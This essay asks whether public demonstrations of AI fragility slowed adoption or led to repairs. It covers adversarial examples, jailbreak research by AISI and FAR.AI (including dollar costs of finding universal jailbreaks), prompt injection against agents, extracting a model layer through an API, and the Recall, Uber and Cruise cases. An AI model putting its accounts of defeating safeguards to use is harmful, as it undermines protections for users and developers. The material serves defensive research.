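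Adversarial examples helped make the case for government research into AI defences. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Its *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) used the altered stop sign to explain why the programme was needed. GARD's researchers produced a public testbed, a software toolbox and a dataset for testing defences. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Pentagon had created to speed up its adoption of AI. A demonstration of fragility thus led to research that was supposed to help AI spread,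 though nobody has published an estimate of whether it did.

DARPA's later programme, SABER, tests whole military systems under realistic conditions. *SABER* states that attacks from the research literature "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the real risk is largely unknown. The programme began in 2025 and is due to run for 24 months, with exercises on unmanned ground vehicles and then drones. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for one of the companies involved. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that the army needs such testing before it can deploy unmanned ground vehicles at full scale. If the army follows this advice, laboratory attacks will have delayed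 a deployment, at least until the vehicles pass the tests.

Civilian government agencies have mostly offered guidance, such as NIST's reference work on attacks and defences. A workshop held in 2022 by Georgetown and Stanford researchers advised against changing anti-hacking laws to cover AI. Its report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), recommends that organizations manage the risk throughout a system's life and that governments provide places to test models.

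The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against adversarial attack. The University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* calls this an "impossibly high bar" if one takes "resilient" at face value. Under that reading, regulators could keep almost any high-risk system off the market, but if they accepted reasonable precautions, they would mainly add testing and paperwork.

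### What organizations did

The best early evidence on adoption is a Microsoft study, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), based on interviews with developers and security staff at 28 organizations, 22 of them in fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity. Of the 25 organizations that answered whether they secured their machine learning systems against attack, 22 did not. Only 6 of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, more worried about fraudulent emails and malware, said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

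Ten organizations said the attack that would hurt them most was poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Two chose adversarial examples, and none chose the physical kind, such as the altered stop sign. Kumar and colleagues suggest that no one chose physical attacks because none of the organizations made things like cars or drones. They also think the concern about poisoning may be explained by Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations and was taught by Twitter users to post racist messages. One financial company mentioned Tay specifically. An embarrassing public failure of a real product seems to have made a stronger impression on these organizations than the scientific literature did.

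Many of the security analysts also expected software from companies like Google and Facebook to have built-in protection against such attacks, and some organizations that rented AI services left protection to the supplier. Buyers who believe somebody else has dealt with the problem will not hold back after a demonstration.

All 28 organizations were already using machine learning, so we cannot learn from the interviews how many others had considered it and been put off. The interviews do show that organizations could adopt it in sensitive fields without defending it. Other interviews support this. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a study of 72 participants by Boenisch and colleagues, who found that practitioners knew little about these threats because they put functionality first.

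### Why the effect on adoption was weak

One explanation is that hardly anyone was carrying out these attacks. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that practitioners have given defences low priority because real attackers use simple tactics. The title refers to the calculations behind most laboratory attacks. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose AI system detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and those the researchers examined more closely used tricks known for decades.

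This evidence may miss successful attacks. The 9,000 pages were those the system had flagged as uncertain, so a page that fooled it completely would not be among them. Incident databases rely on somebody noticing and reporting an attack, and a successful evasion may look like an ordinary error. In their presentation of the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could also search for a weakness by trial and error. Musser and colleagues mention some evidence of criminals exploiting deep learning systems but agree that most attacks had occurred in research settings. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the lack of concrete evidence of such attacks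 on network intrusion detection systems as a reason not to pay for expensive defences.

Another explanation is that defences cost more than they save. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model with a robust one, meaning one that is hard to fool. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs. The two error rates are then

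ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + pA

robust model: 1 − A + z

If all errors are equally bad, the robust model is better only when the accuracy it gives up is less than the standard model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, robustness is worth at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. This leaves out the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues say can be 100 to over 1,000 times higher for a robust model.

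By this formula, the face-recognition defence in the FAR.AI essay, which lowered accuracy by 5.43 points, would be worthwhile only if attacks made up more than 5.5% of all inputs, which few companies would expect. But Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. If it does 100 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.06%, or one input in 1,700. A bank could plausibly face that many attacks, while a photo-sorting app probably would not. The formula therefore supports their advice for most companies, but not for those where a single successful attack would do great harm.

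Few organizations probably made such a calculation. Only 5 of the 28 in the Microsoft interviews had a working knowledge of these attacks, and an organization can't reject a defence as too expensive if it doesn't know the defence exists. The cost of defences may explain the decisions of large technology companies with their own experts, but the lack of visible losses better explains why everyone else paid so little attention.

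Organizations also had easier ways to protect themselves. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers that combine AI with other methods, and a spammer has to get past all of them without seeing how they work. Raff and colleagues recommend requiring a credit card to register, having people check a random sample of the model's decisions, and retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, among other measures. In a study they cite, attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time when the attacker had imperfect knowledge of the model, compared with 100% when the attacker knew everything about it.

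These measures work less well when attackers can study their own copy of the product. In one of the eight cases that Raff and colleagues reviewed, researchers took apart the antivirus program Cylance and found text that made it accept malicious files. Anyone could have bought a copy and done the same, and Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a more robust model was one of the few practical remedies. Their cases also include a theft from a government tax system, so such attacks have caused at least some financial loss.

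### AI agents and the view that the warnings were early

The argument that attackers rarely bother with adversarial examples is much weaker for AI agents. Apruzzese and colleagues expect attackers to choose the easiest method that works. Fooling an image classifier usually took expertise and computing power, whereas a prompt injection can be a few sentences of ordinary English on a web page. A successful attack may also be worth more, because an agent can send messages and spend money. There had still been no large public losses when Willison asked in 2025 whether anyone would care without them. That may have been because few people had yet given agents much access, so the lack of losses is weak evidence of what will happen once more people do.

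Defences are still costly and unreliable. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that language models have made the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. An image classifier fails if it mislabels a slightly altered picture, which is easy to check. Checking whether an agent has been misled is harder, because it may read any text and can legitimately take many different actions. Developers have had some success with safeguards for language models, but the paper argued in 2025 that progress had become difficult even to measure.

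Simple protections still help, but they take away some of the autonomy that customers pay for in an agent. Requiring a credit card does not stop an attacker who never registers and only writes a web page that the agent later reads. Checking a sample of decisions may reveal a problem only after the agent has sent an email. A company can require a person to approve every important action, much as Tesla relies on the driver, but the agent then does less unsupervised, even if it keeps all its users. The same protections that let companies ignore the weakness in image classifiers therefore slow the deployment of agents.

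Some researchers think that the old warnings were right but early. Participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues describe expected attacks to increase as AI spread, especially where criminals could make money or governments could gain a strategic advantage. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, argue that a broken safeguard deserves attention even if the harm it allows today is moderate, because later models will be able to do more damage. They also point out that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times can happen every time if an attacker knows how to cause it.

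A warning without a date is hard to prove wrong, which is the difficulty with this view. In 2019 DARPA feared chaos "in the near future" when attack methods matured. Six years later it still said that nobody had practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. However, the warnings make more sense as claims about which systems are exposed than about when attacks will come. In 2019 a Tesla driver was supposed to be watching the road, and most image classifiers could do little harm by themselves. On this reading, losses should appear first where an attacker can profit and no person checks the result, and a company can learn little from a long quiet period under supervision about what will happen when it removes the supervisor.

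## Whether disclosure makes developers fix the flaw

Tesla had fixed the main software flaw described in Tencent's report before the report appeared, so that case can't show whether publicity makes developers act. To find out, researchers need records of many flaws, some public and some known only to the developer, with the date of each repair. Ordinary software has by far the best records of this kind.

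### Patch speed in ordinary software

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues compiled such records from CERT/CC, a US centre that receives reports of software flaws and passes them on to vendors, and SecurityFocus, a website where people published flaws. They use "disclosure" to mean publishing a flaw before the vendor has released a patch.

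They analysed the data with a survival model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Here a flaw "survives" until the vendor patches it. The method can also use flaws that were still unpatched when the data ended, which a simple average of patch times would have to leave out. It estimates the hazard, which is the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a particular day if it hasn't done so yet. In the usual form of the model,

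hazard = baseline hazard × e^(β × disclosure + effects of other features)

where disclosure is 1 if the flaw is public and 0 if it is not, and the other features include how severe the flaw is. Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, which corresponds to e^β = 2.37. In the journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), they describe the increase as nearly two and a half times, so the result hardly changed.

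The 2.37 multiplier applies to the chance of a patch on any given day, not to the number of flaws vendors eventually patch. Suppose a vendor that keeps a flaw private has a 2% chance of releasing the patch on any given day. Half of its flaws would then have a patch after about 34 days. If the flaws were public from the start, the daily chance would be 2.37 × 2%, or about 4.7%, and half would have a patch after about 14 days. Arora and colleagues estimated from real data that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

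Factors besides publicity also affected how quickly vendors patched flaws. Vendors patched severe flaws sooner, and open source vendors were quicker than others. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, perhaps because the centre had good contacts with them and added useful analysis to each report. A trusted go-between may therefore speed up repairs, beyond any effect of publicity.

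However, the result depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, reanalyses the study's data on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, vendors took longer to patch public flaws than private ones. The post suggests that people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors dealt with those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, it reports that patches for private flaws took 35% longer on average, or 63% longer in a later version of the model.

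The post's printed output conflicts with these figures, which appear to confirm the original study. The post uses a Cox model, in which a positive coefficient means the event happens sooner. The coefficient for private reporting averages about +0.3, which would mean that vendors were 35% more likely to patch a private flaw on any given day. The coefficients for severe flaws and open source vendors are also positive, consistent with the faster patching that Arora and colleagues found in both cases. Unless the post has reversed the labels on its main variable, its model matches the raw data and contradicts the original study. The estimated effect also changes direction between 2001 and 2003, and the model fits poorly (R² = 0.148).

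Arora and colleagues' result is still more reliable, because they checked it against a second public dataset. But the 137% figure is imprecise if a different model of the same flaws can reverse its sign. People also choose which flaws to publish, which can bias the comparison. When a researcher publishes because a vendor has ignored private reports, that adds a slow vendor to the public group and makes disclosure look less effective than it is. Publishing because a patch is nearly ready makes disclosure look more effective than it is.

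Private and public reports also differ less than they did in 2003. Researchers now commonly give a vendor a fixed period, often 90 days, before they publish the details, so the vendor faces some of the pressure of publicity before anything is public.

### Whether more reports overwhelm the people who write patches

Even a developer that wants to fix every flaw may lack the staff. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) examined the effects of a sudden rise in disclosed flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a few large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Mosk compared 13 organizations in the programme with 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models.

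The organizations with access increased their disclosures by about 120% relative to the Chinese companies, or 36 more disclosures per organization each month. But compared with 26 large companies outside China, their disclosures rose by only about 40% up to May 2026, and the statistical evidence for that increase is weaker.

The extra work did not slow the repairs that outsiders could observe. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors, records when it reported each flaw and when the vendor fixed it. Before Project Glasswing, the participating vendors had fixed only 28% of these flaws within 90 days. Afterwards they did not slow down relative to other vendors, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which pass many of the fixes on to users, still took a median of one day to do so.

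These measurements cover only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed. The 13 organizations disclosed about 470 more flaws a month than expected, and at that rate disclosing 10,000 would take about 21 months. As Mosk acknowledges, undisclosed flaws that outsiders cannot count may therefore be accumulating.

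The additional disclosures do not seem to have helped attackers. Compared with the Chinese companies, the share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. Much of this fall comes from the rise in disclosures. If disclosures rise by 120% and the number of exploited flaws stays the same, the share falls by 55%. Still, attackers did not exploit more flaws, even though many more were disclosed.

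Project Glasswing is better evidence of developers' capacity to fix flaws than of their motivation to do so. The companies had found many of the additional flaws themselves, and vendors usually publish a flaw together with its fix. Their experience suggests that well-staffed companies can handle a large increase in reports about ordinary code, but we can't infer from it whether a reluctant developer would act on an embarrassing report about its AI.

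### Three named companies and two unnamed ones

The closest thing to a controlled test on AI products concerns biased errors, not attacks. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that classify a face as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies a version without company names in December 2017 and published the names in February 2018.

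*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows each system's overall error rate and the gap between the groups it classified best and worst. The 2018 overall rates for the three companies named in the original study are calculated from their earlier rates and the reported reductions.

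| Company | Named in the original study | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between groups, 2017 | Gap between groups, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
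| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months, and all three improved most on darker-skinned women. By then, both unnamed companies had higher error rates than any of the named ones. We would not expect such a clean split if being named made no difference, although with five companies it could happen by chance.

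The main weakness is that the table has no 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos, because nobody had tested them. A proper comparison would subtract the improvement of these unnamed companies from that of the named ones. If Amazon's error rate had fallen from 17% to 8.7% over the same period, it would have improved as much as Face++ without being in the study. Kairos also knew about the research, since its chief executive responded to it publicly, so it can't be treated as a company unaffected by the publicity.

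It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from publicity and how much from the private warning, because all three companies knew that publication was coming. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the paper and had updated results ready for the public presentation. Microsoft and Megvii took about 190 days.

This was a favourable case for repair. The companies could reduce the errors by training on more varied photographs, and nobody was looking for new ways to fool the improved systems. The repair also made the product more accurate overall, which a company would want anyway. A defence against adversarial examples may make a product less accurate overall, as with the face-recognition defence in the FAR.AI essay.

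Even so, the repair was fairly narrow, and better gender classification did not mean the industry had solved the wider problem. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. IBM's own test of its new system also gave an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only answers in which the system was at least 99% confident. The independent test gave 16.97%.

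Neither study measured deployment. After protests over racial equality in June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon paused sales of the technology to police. The original study may have contributed, since civil rights groups and politicians had cited it when they called for restrictions. But IBM and Microsoft had improved their products and still stopped selling them to police at the same time as Amazon, which suggests that the protests mattered more than whether a company had fixed its errors.

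### Safeguards on language models

People keep looking for new ways to jailbreak language models, so a fix has to withstand attacks devised after it was made. The best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse working on the earlier model and more than 7 hours on the later one.

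The experts broke the earlier model with a publicly known weakness, but had to develop a new attack for the later one. This is consistent with developers studying published jailbreaks and blocking them. However, AISI does not identify the two models, so some of the fortyfold difference may be due to differences between companies rather than progress over time. AISI had also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

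Progress against jailbreaks has been greatest where companies have invested most. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. More capable models are not automatically safer. AISI found almost no relation between a model's ability and its resistance to attack in data from a public competition (R² = 0.097). Companies had reasons other than bad publicity to protect against biological misuse, including the results of their own pre-release tests. The improvement shows that developers can make jailbreaks harder, but it doesn't show that public demonstrations persuaded them to.

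New attacks have continued to defeat the strongest safeguards. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. In July OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described the company's most intensive testing so far, including more than 700,000 hours of computing time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of the card by the security company Penligent, reports that AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks AISI reported.

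This is fairly direct evidence that reporting a jailbreak gets that jailbreak fixed. AISI's reports also had a deadline, since OpenAI wanted to release the model. But if each round of fixes is followed by another successful round of attacks, the number of jailbreaks fixed is a poor measure of the model's safety. The time or money needed to find the next one is a better measure.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated the cost of developing a universal jailbreak for each of four models, meaning one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It ran several hundred thousand prompts that combined known jailbreak techniques. An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested cost $58 to develop, and a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol,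 and estimated that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000.

This is compatible with AISI's success against GPT-5.6 within hours. FAR.AI's program recombined known techniques, whereas AISI's experts could invent new ones, and OpenAI had already blocked the attacks AISI reported. The $14,000 is therefore the cost of one kind of search, and a skilled person might need to spend much less. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks roughly tenfold for some models.

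The results for Grok and Gemini count against the idea that publicity is enough. Some of the successful jailbreaks used parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes, and other developers already used defences against every type of weakness that FAR.AI found. The methods and the remedies were public, yet two large developers had not applied the remedies well enough. FAR.AI has now named both developers in a ranking, much as Buolamwini and Gebru named Microsoft, IBM and Megvii. If FAR.AI tests their next models in the same way, it can measure how much they improve after being named, though it will need unnamed companies for comparison.

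Some developers may not hear about flaws at all. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. If they are right, some jailbreaks go unfixed because the people who found them were afraid to report them, and a better reporting system would get more flaws fixed than more publicity would.

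A better reporting system would still have to settle who is responsible for fixing a flaw. When an email assistant built on another company's model obeys a prompt injection, the model's developer could train the model to resist it, or the assistant's maker could limit what the assistant may do. *Position: Mind the Gap* (2024) lists who owns a vulnerability among the unresolved problems in AI security reporting, and argues that simply adapting the existing process for software will fail.

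### Fixing the demonstrated case and fixing its cause

In ordinary software, a programmer can often fix the cause of a flaw by changing a few lines. Suppose a program crashes when someone enters a name longer than 100 letters. The programmer can add a check that rejects all longer names, including those no attacker has tried, and can easily test it by entering names of 100 and 101 letters.

Whether a language model answers a dangerous question depends on billions of numbers set through training, rather than on a line of code. The developer can't adjust those numbers one by one with predictable results, but can train the model to refuse the reported jailbreak, or add a safety classifier that recognizes it, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5. Both methods learn from examples, so they protect best against similar attacks. An attacker who changes the wording enough may get through, much as new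 attackers got past KataGo's repair.

It can be hard to tell whether a fix has worked. The same jailbreak may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, which is why Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports include how often the bad output appears. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on 5% of independent attempts and the developer's fix does nothing. A tester who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no success and concluding that the fix works. To reduce that chance below 5%, the tester needs 59 attempts.

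A partial fix may also help less than it appears to. If a fix lowers a jailbreak's success rate from 5% to 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times still has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. So developers have to detect repeated attempts as well as block individual ones. OpenAI says it detects repeated attempts by looking for unsafe patterns across conversations.

OpenAI's tests show how a product can become safer without much change to the model's basic weakness. Scores on known prompt injections against connectors, which link the model to other services, rose from 0.65 out of 1 for GPT-5.1 to 1.00 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores on known attacks against search and similar tools rose from 0.42 to 0.91. But when OpenAI tested jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 Sol without the surrounding safeguards, the model did about as well as its recent predecessors. Much of the product's improvement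 seems to come from the classifiers and monitoring around the model.

Classifiers around a model help only if whoever runs the model keeps them on. AISI points out that anyone running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can switch off the classifiers and cheaply remove the model's training to refuse. The developer can't patch copies that others have already downloaded, so a publicly known jailbreak may work on those copies indefinitely, even if the developer releases a better version.

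A developer that runs its model on its own computers can change the safeguards for every user at once. With ordinary software, each user has to install a patch after the company releases it, and Mosk could not measure whether users did. A fix to a hosted model may therefore reach users faster than a software patch, though it may also be narrower.

A more general remedy for misuse is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that a jailbreak can't extract it. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight models for protein research removed harmful abilities without much damage to useful ones. But the protection might not last if someone trained the model further. Filtering also does little against prompt injection, because an agent that can send a helpful email can also send a harmful one.

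Instead of fixing a flaw, developers can limit its consequences by restricting what a system will do. According to OpenAI, the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models. They also interrupt some harmless work, so OpenAI lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. A broad restriction can stop attacks that nobody has demonstrated yet, but it makes the system less convenient to use. A developer may therefore prefer a narrow fix, even if it expects to need another one soon.

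### Two redesigns

Developers sometimes go further and change a product's design. Microsoft did so with Recall, a Windows feature it announced on May 20, 2024, and planned to ship on new computers from June 18. Recall regularly saves pictures of the user's screen and uses AI to make them searchable, so the user can find a web page or message they saw weeks ago. Within days of the announcement, security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, showed that other programs on the computer could read the saved text. A thief who got malicious software onto the machine could have copied a record of almost everything the owner had done on it.

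On June 7 Microsoft announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and that users would have to identify themselves before searching it. Six days later it cancelled the June launch. It then rebuilt the storage so that Recall encrypts the pictures and processes them in a protected part of the computer, and it let users remove the feature. Microsoft released Recall to owners of compatible computers on April 25, 2025, about ten months later than planned.

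Microsoft's Recall is one of the clearest cases in which publicity delayed and changed an AI product. The criticism was specific and came before the launch, and Microsoft's changes matched it. But the main flaw was in how an ordinary program stored its data, so Microsoft could address it with established methods such as encryption, without making an AI model more robust. Recall is therefore better evidence about whether a company will respond to strong criticism than about whether it can repair fragile AI.

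Microsoft also added a filter to stop Recall from saving things like card numbers and passwords, but it worked less well than the new storage. When Tom's Hardware tested a preview in December 2024, the filter worked on the payment pages of two online shops but missed a card number typed into a text file. The filter has to recognize each case, while the new storage protects every picture whatever it contains. The redesigned Recall also still recorded the screen, which some critics considered the real problem. In May 2025 the messaging service Signal changed its Windows app to prevent Recall from capturing conversations.

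A quieter redesign followed private reports that outsiders could extract part of a production language model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., March 2024) showed that ordinary customers could recover one layer of certain models through the application programming interface (API), which lets other software use a model. For two older OpenAI models, this cost less than $20. The layer is a small part of a model and isn't enough to copy the whole product, but companies treat even its size as a secret.

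The researchers told every company they knew to be vulnerable before publishing, and got OpenAI's permission before extracting the layers. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. OpenAI restricted how customers could combine certain options, which took a useful feature away from some developers. Nobody had to withdraw or retrain a model, and ChatGPT users would not have noticed.

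The API change protects more than blocking the researchers' particular queries would have, because it limits the information any customer can obtain. Customers still need the model's answers, though, and those always reveal something about the model. OpenAI and Google could make extraction slower and more expensive, but to rule it out they would have to stop selling access.

The extraction case also shows why the number of published demonstrations can be a misleading measure of pressure on developers. By the time the public learned how the attack worked, companies had already made the important changes, and the attack was harder to use. Keeping the flaw secret would probably not have protected the companies for long, because another group of researchers independently discovered a similar method and published it in the same month.

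## Autonomous vehicle failures and the regulators' response

Microsoft decided for itself when Recall was ready to return, but a company that wants to carry passengers in driverless cars usually needs a government's permission, which the government can withdraw. In California, the company needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run the cars with nobody at the wheel, and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers and charge them.

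The US government does not approve autonomous vehicles in advance, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls. In a software recall, the company files a public report describing the defect and updates the software, often before filing, and nobody has to return a car. Such a recall therefore mostly documents a repair, whereas a change to a permit can take cars off the road within days.

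### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, as an unknown object and as a bicycle, and lost track of her path each time the classification changed. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It recognized the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to prevent false alarms. The safety driver was watching a television show on a phone.

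News outlets reported the death the next day, and the police released video from the car that week. Uber immediately stopped testing in every city. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state, which until then had placed few requirements on companies testing there. Uber let its California permit lapse and closed its Arizona operation, cutting about 300 jobs. It returned to public roads that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

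The crash thus stopped Uber's road tests for nine months, but it does less to explain why Uber sold its driverless unit. In April 2019, more than a year after Herzberg's death, Toyota, Denso and SoftBank agreed to invest $1 billion in the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Uber sold it to Aurora, another developer of driverless vehicles, in December 2020, at a valuation of about $4 billion. By then the pandemic had reduced demand for rides, and Uber was getting rid of several businesses that lost money. The crash may have lowered the price by putting the unit behind its competitors, but it did not stop investors from funding the unit.

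Toyota and Nvidia paused their own road tests for a time, but otherwise Uber's rivals carried on. Within ten days of the crash, Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, announced plans to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars. Two weeks after the death, California began accepting applications for tests with nobody in the car, as it had planned. In May, SoftBank agreed to put $2.25 billion into Cruise, which belonged to General Motors. In December, Waymo opened a paid service in the suburbs of Phoenix, a few miles from where Herzberg died.

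### Cruise in San Francisco

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian there, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

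The public learned of the collision within hours, but not of the dragging. Early reports focused on the human driver, who had fled, and Cruise showed journalists a video that ended before the robotaxi moved again. The DMV said that Cruise had shown its officials the same shortened video on October 3, and that the department had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later reported that a poor internet connection had interfered with the video in some meetings with regulators, and that Cruise's staff knew about the dragging but had not mentioned it aloud. The firm blamed bad leadership and hostility toward regulators, and did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive them.

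On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, and by the end of the year it had dismissed nine other executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it returned to a few cities with people behind the wheel. GM announced on December 10, 2024, that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

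### The crash, the concealment and the cost

The DMV suspended Cruise both because it considered the cars unsafe and because it found that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. It learned about the dragging and the omission at about the same time, so we can't tell from the date of the order which mattered more.

The DMV's response to an earlier Cruise crash is more informative. In August 2023, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet during the investigation. Nobody accused Cruise of hiding anything, and it kept its permits. The dragging in October was a worse failure, so the DMV might well have gone further even without any concealment, perhaps by stopping the service until Cruise had repaired the software. But Cruise had a repair ready within weeks, when it announced its recall in November, and it still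 never again carried the public in California without a driver.

Other authorities also penalized Cruise for what it had told officials, not for hitting the woman. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving out of its crash reports that the car had dragged her. Cruise also agreed to pay $500,000 in a federal criminal case over a false report, and $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission for withholding information. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for GM, so most of the damage came from losing the permits and the trust of the officials who could restore them.

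A later case at Waymo gives a rough comparison. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) mentions that two federal agencies are investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Waymo itself disclosed the collision and continued to operate in California. But the child was only slightly hurt, so regulators may have treated Waymo differently as much because the injury was minor as because the company was candid.

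The concealment probably did more than the crash to turn a restriction into a long suspension. Whether it also led GM to close Cruise depends on how much GM's costs mattered. GM said that scaling the business would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016 and expected to save over $1 billion a year by stopping. Cruise had already lost about $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, before the crash and the suspension. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint driverless company, Argo AI, without a scandal in October 2022 because they did not expect it to make money soon enough.

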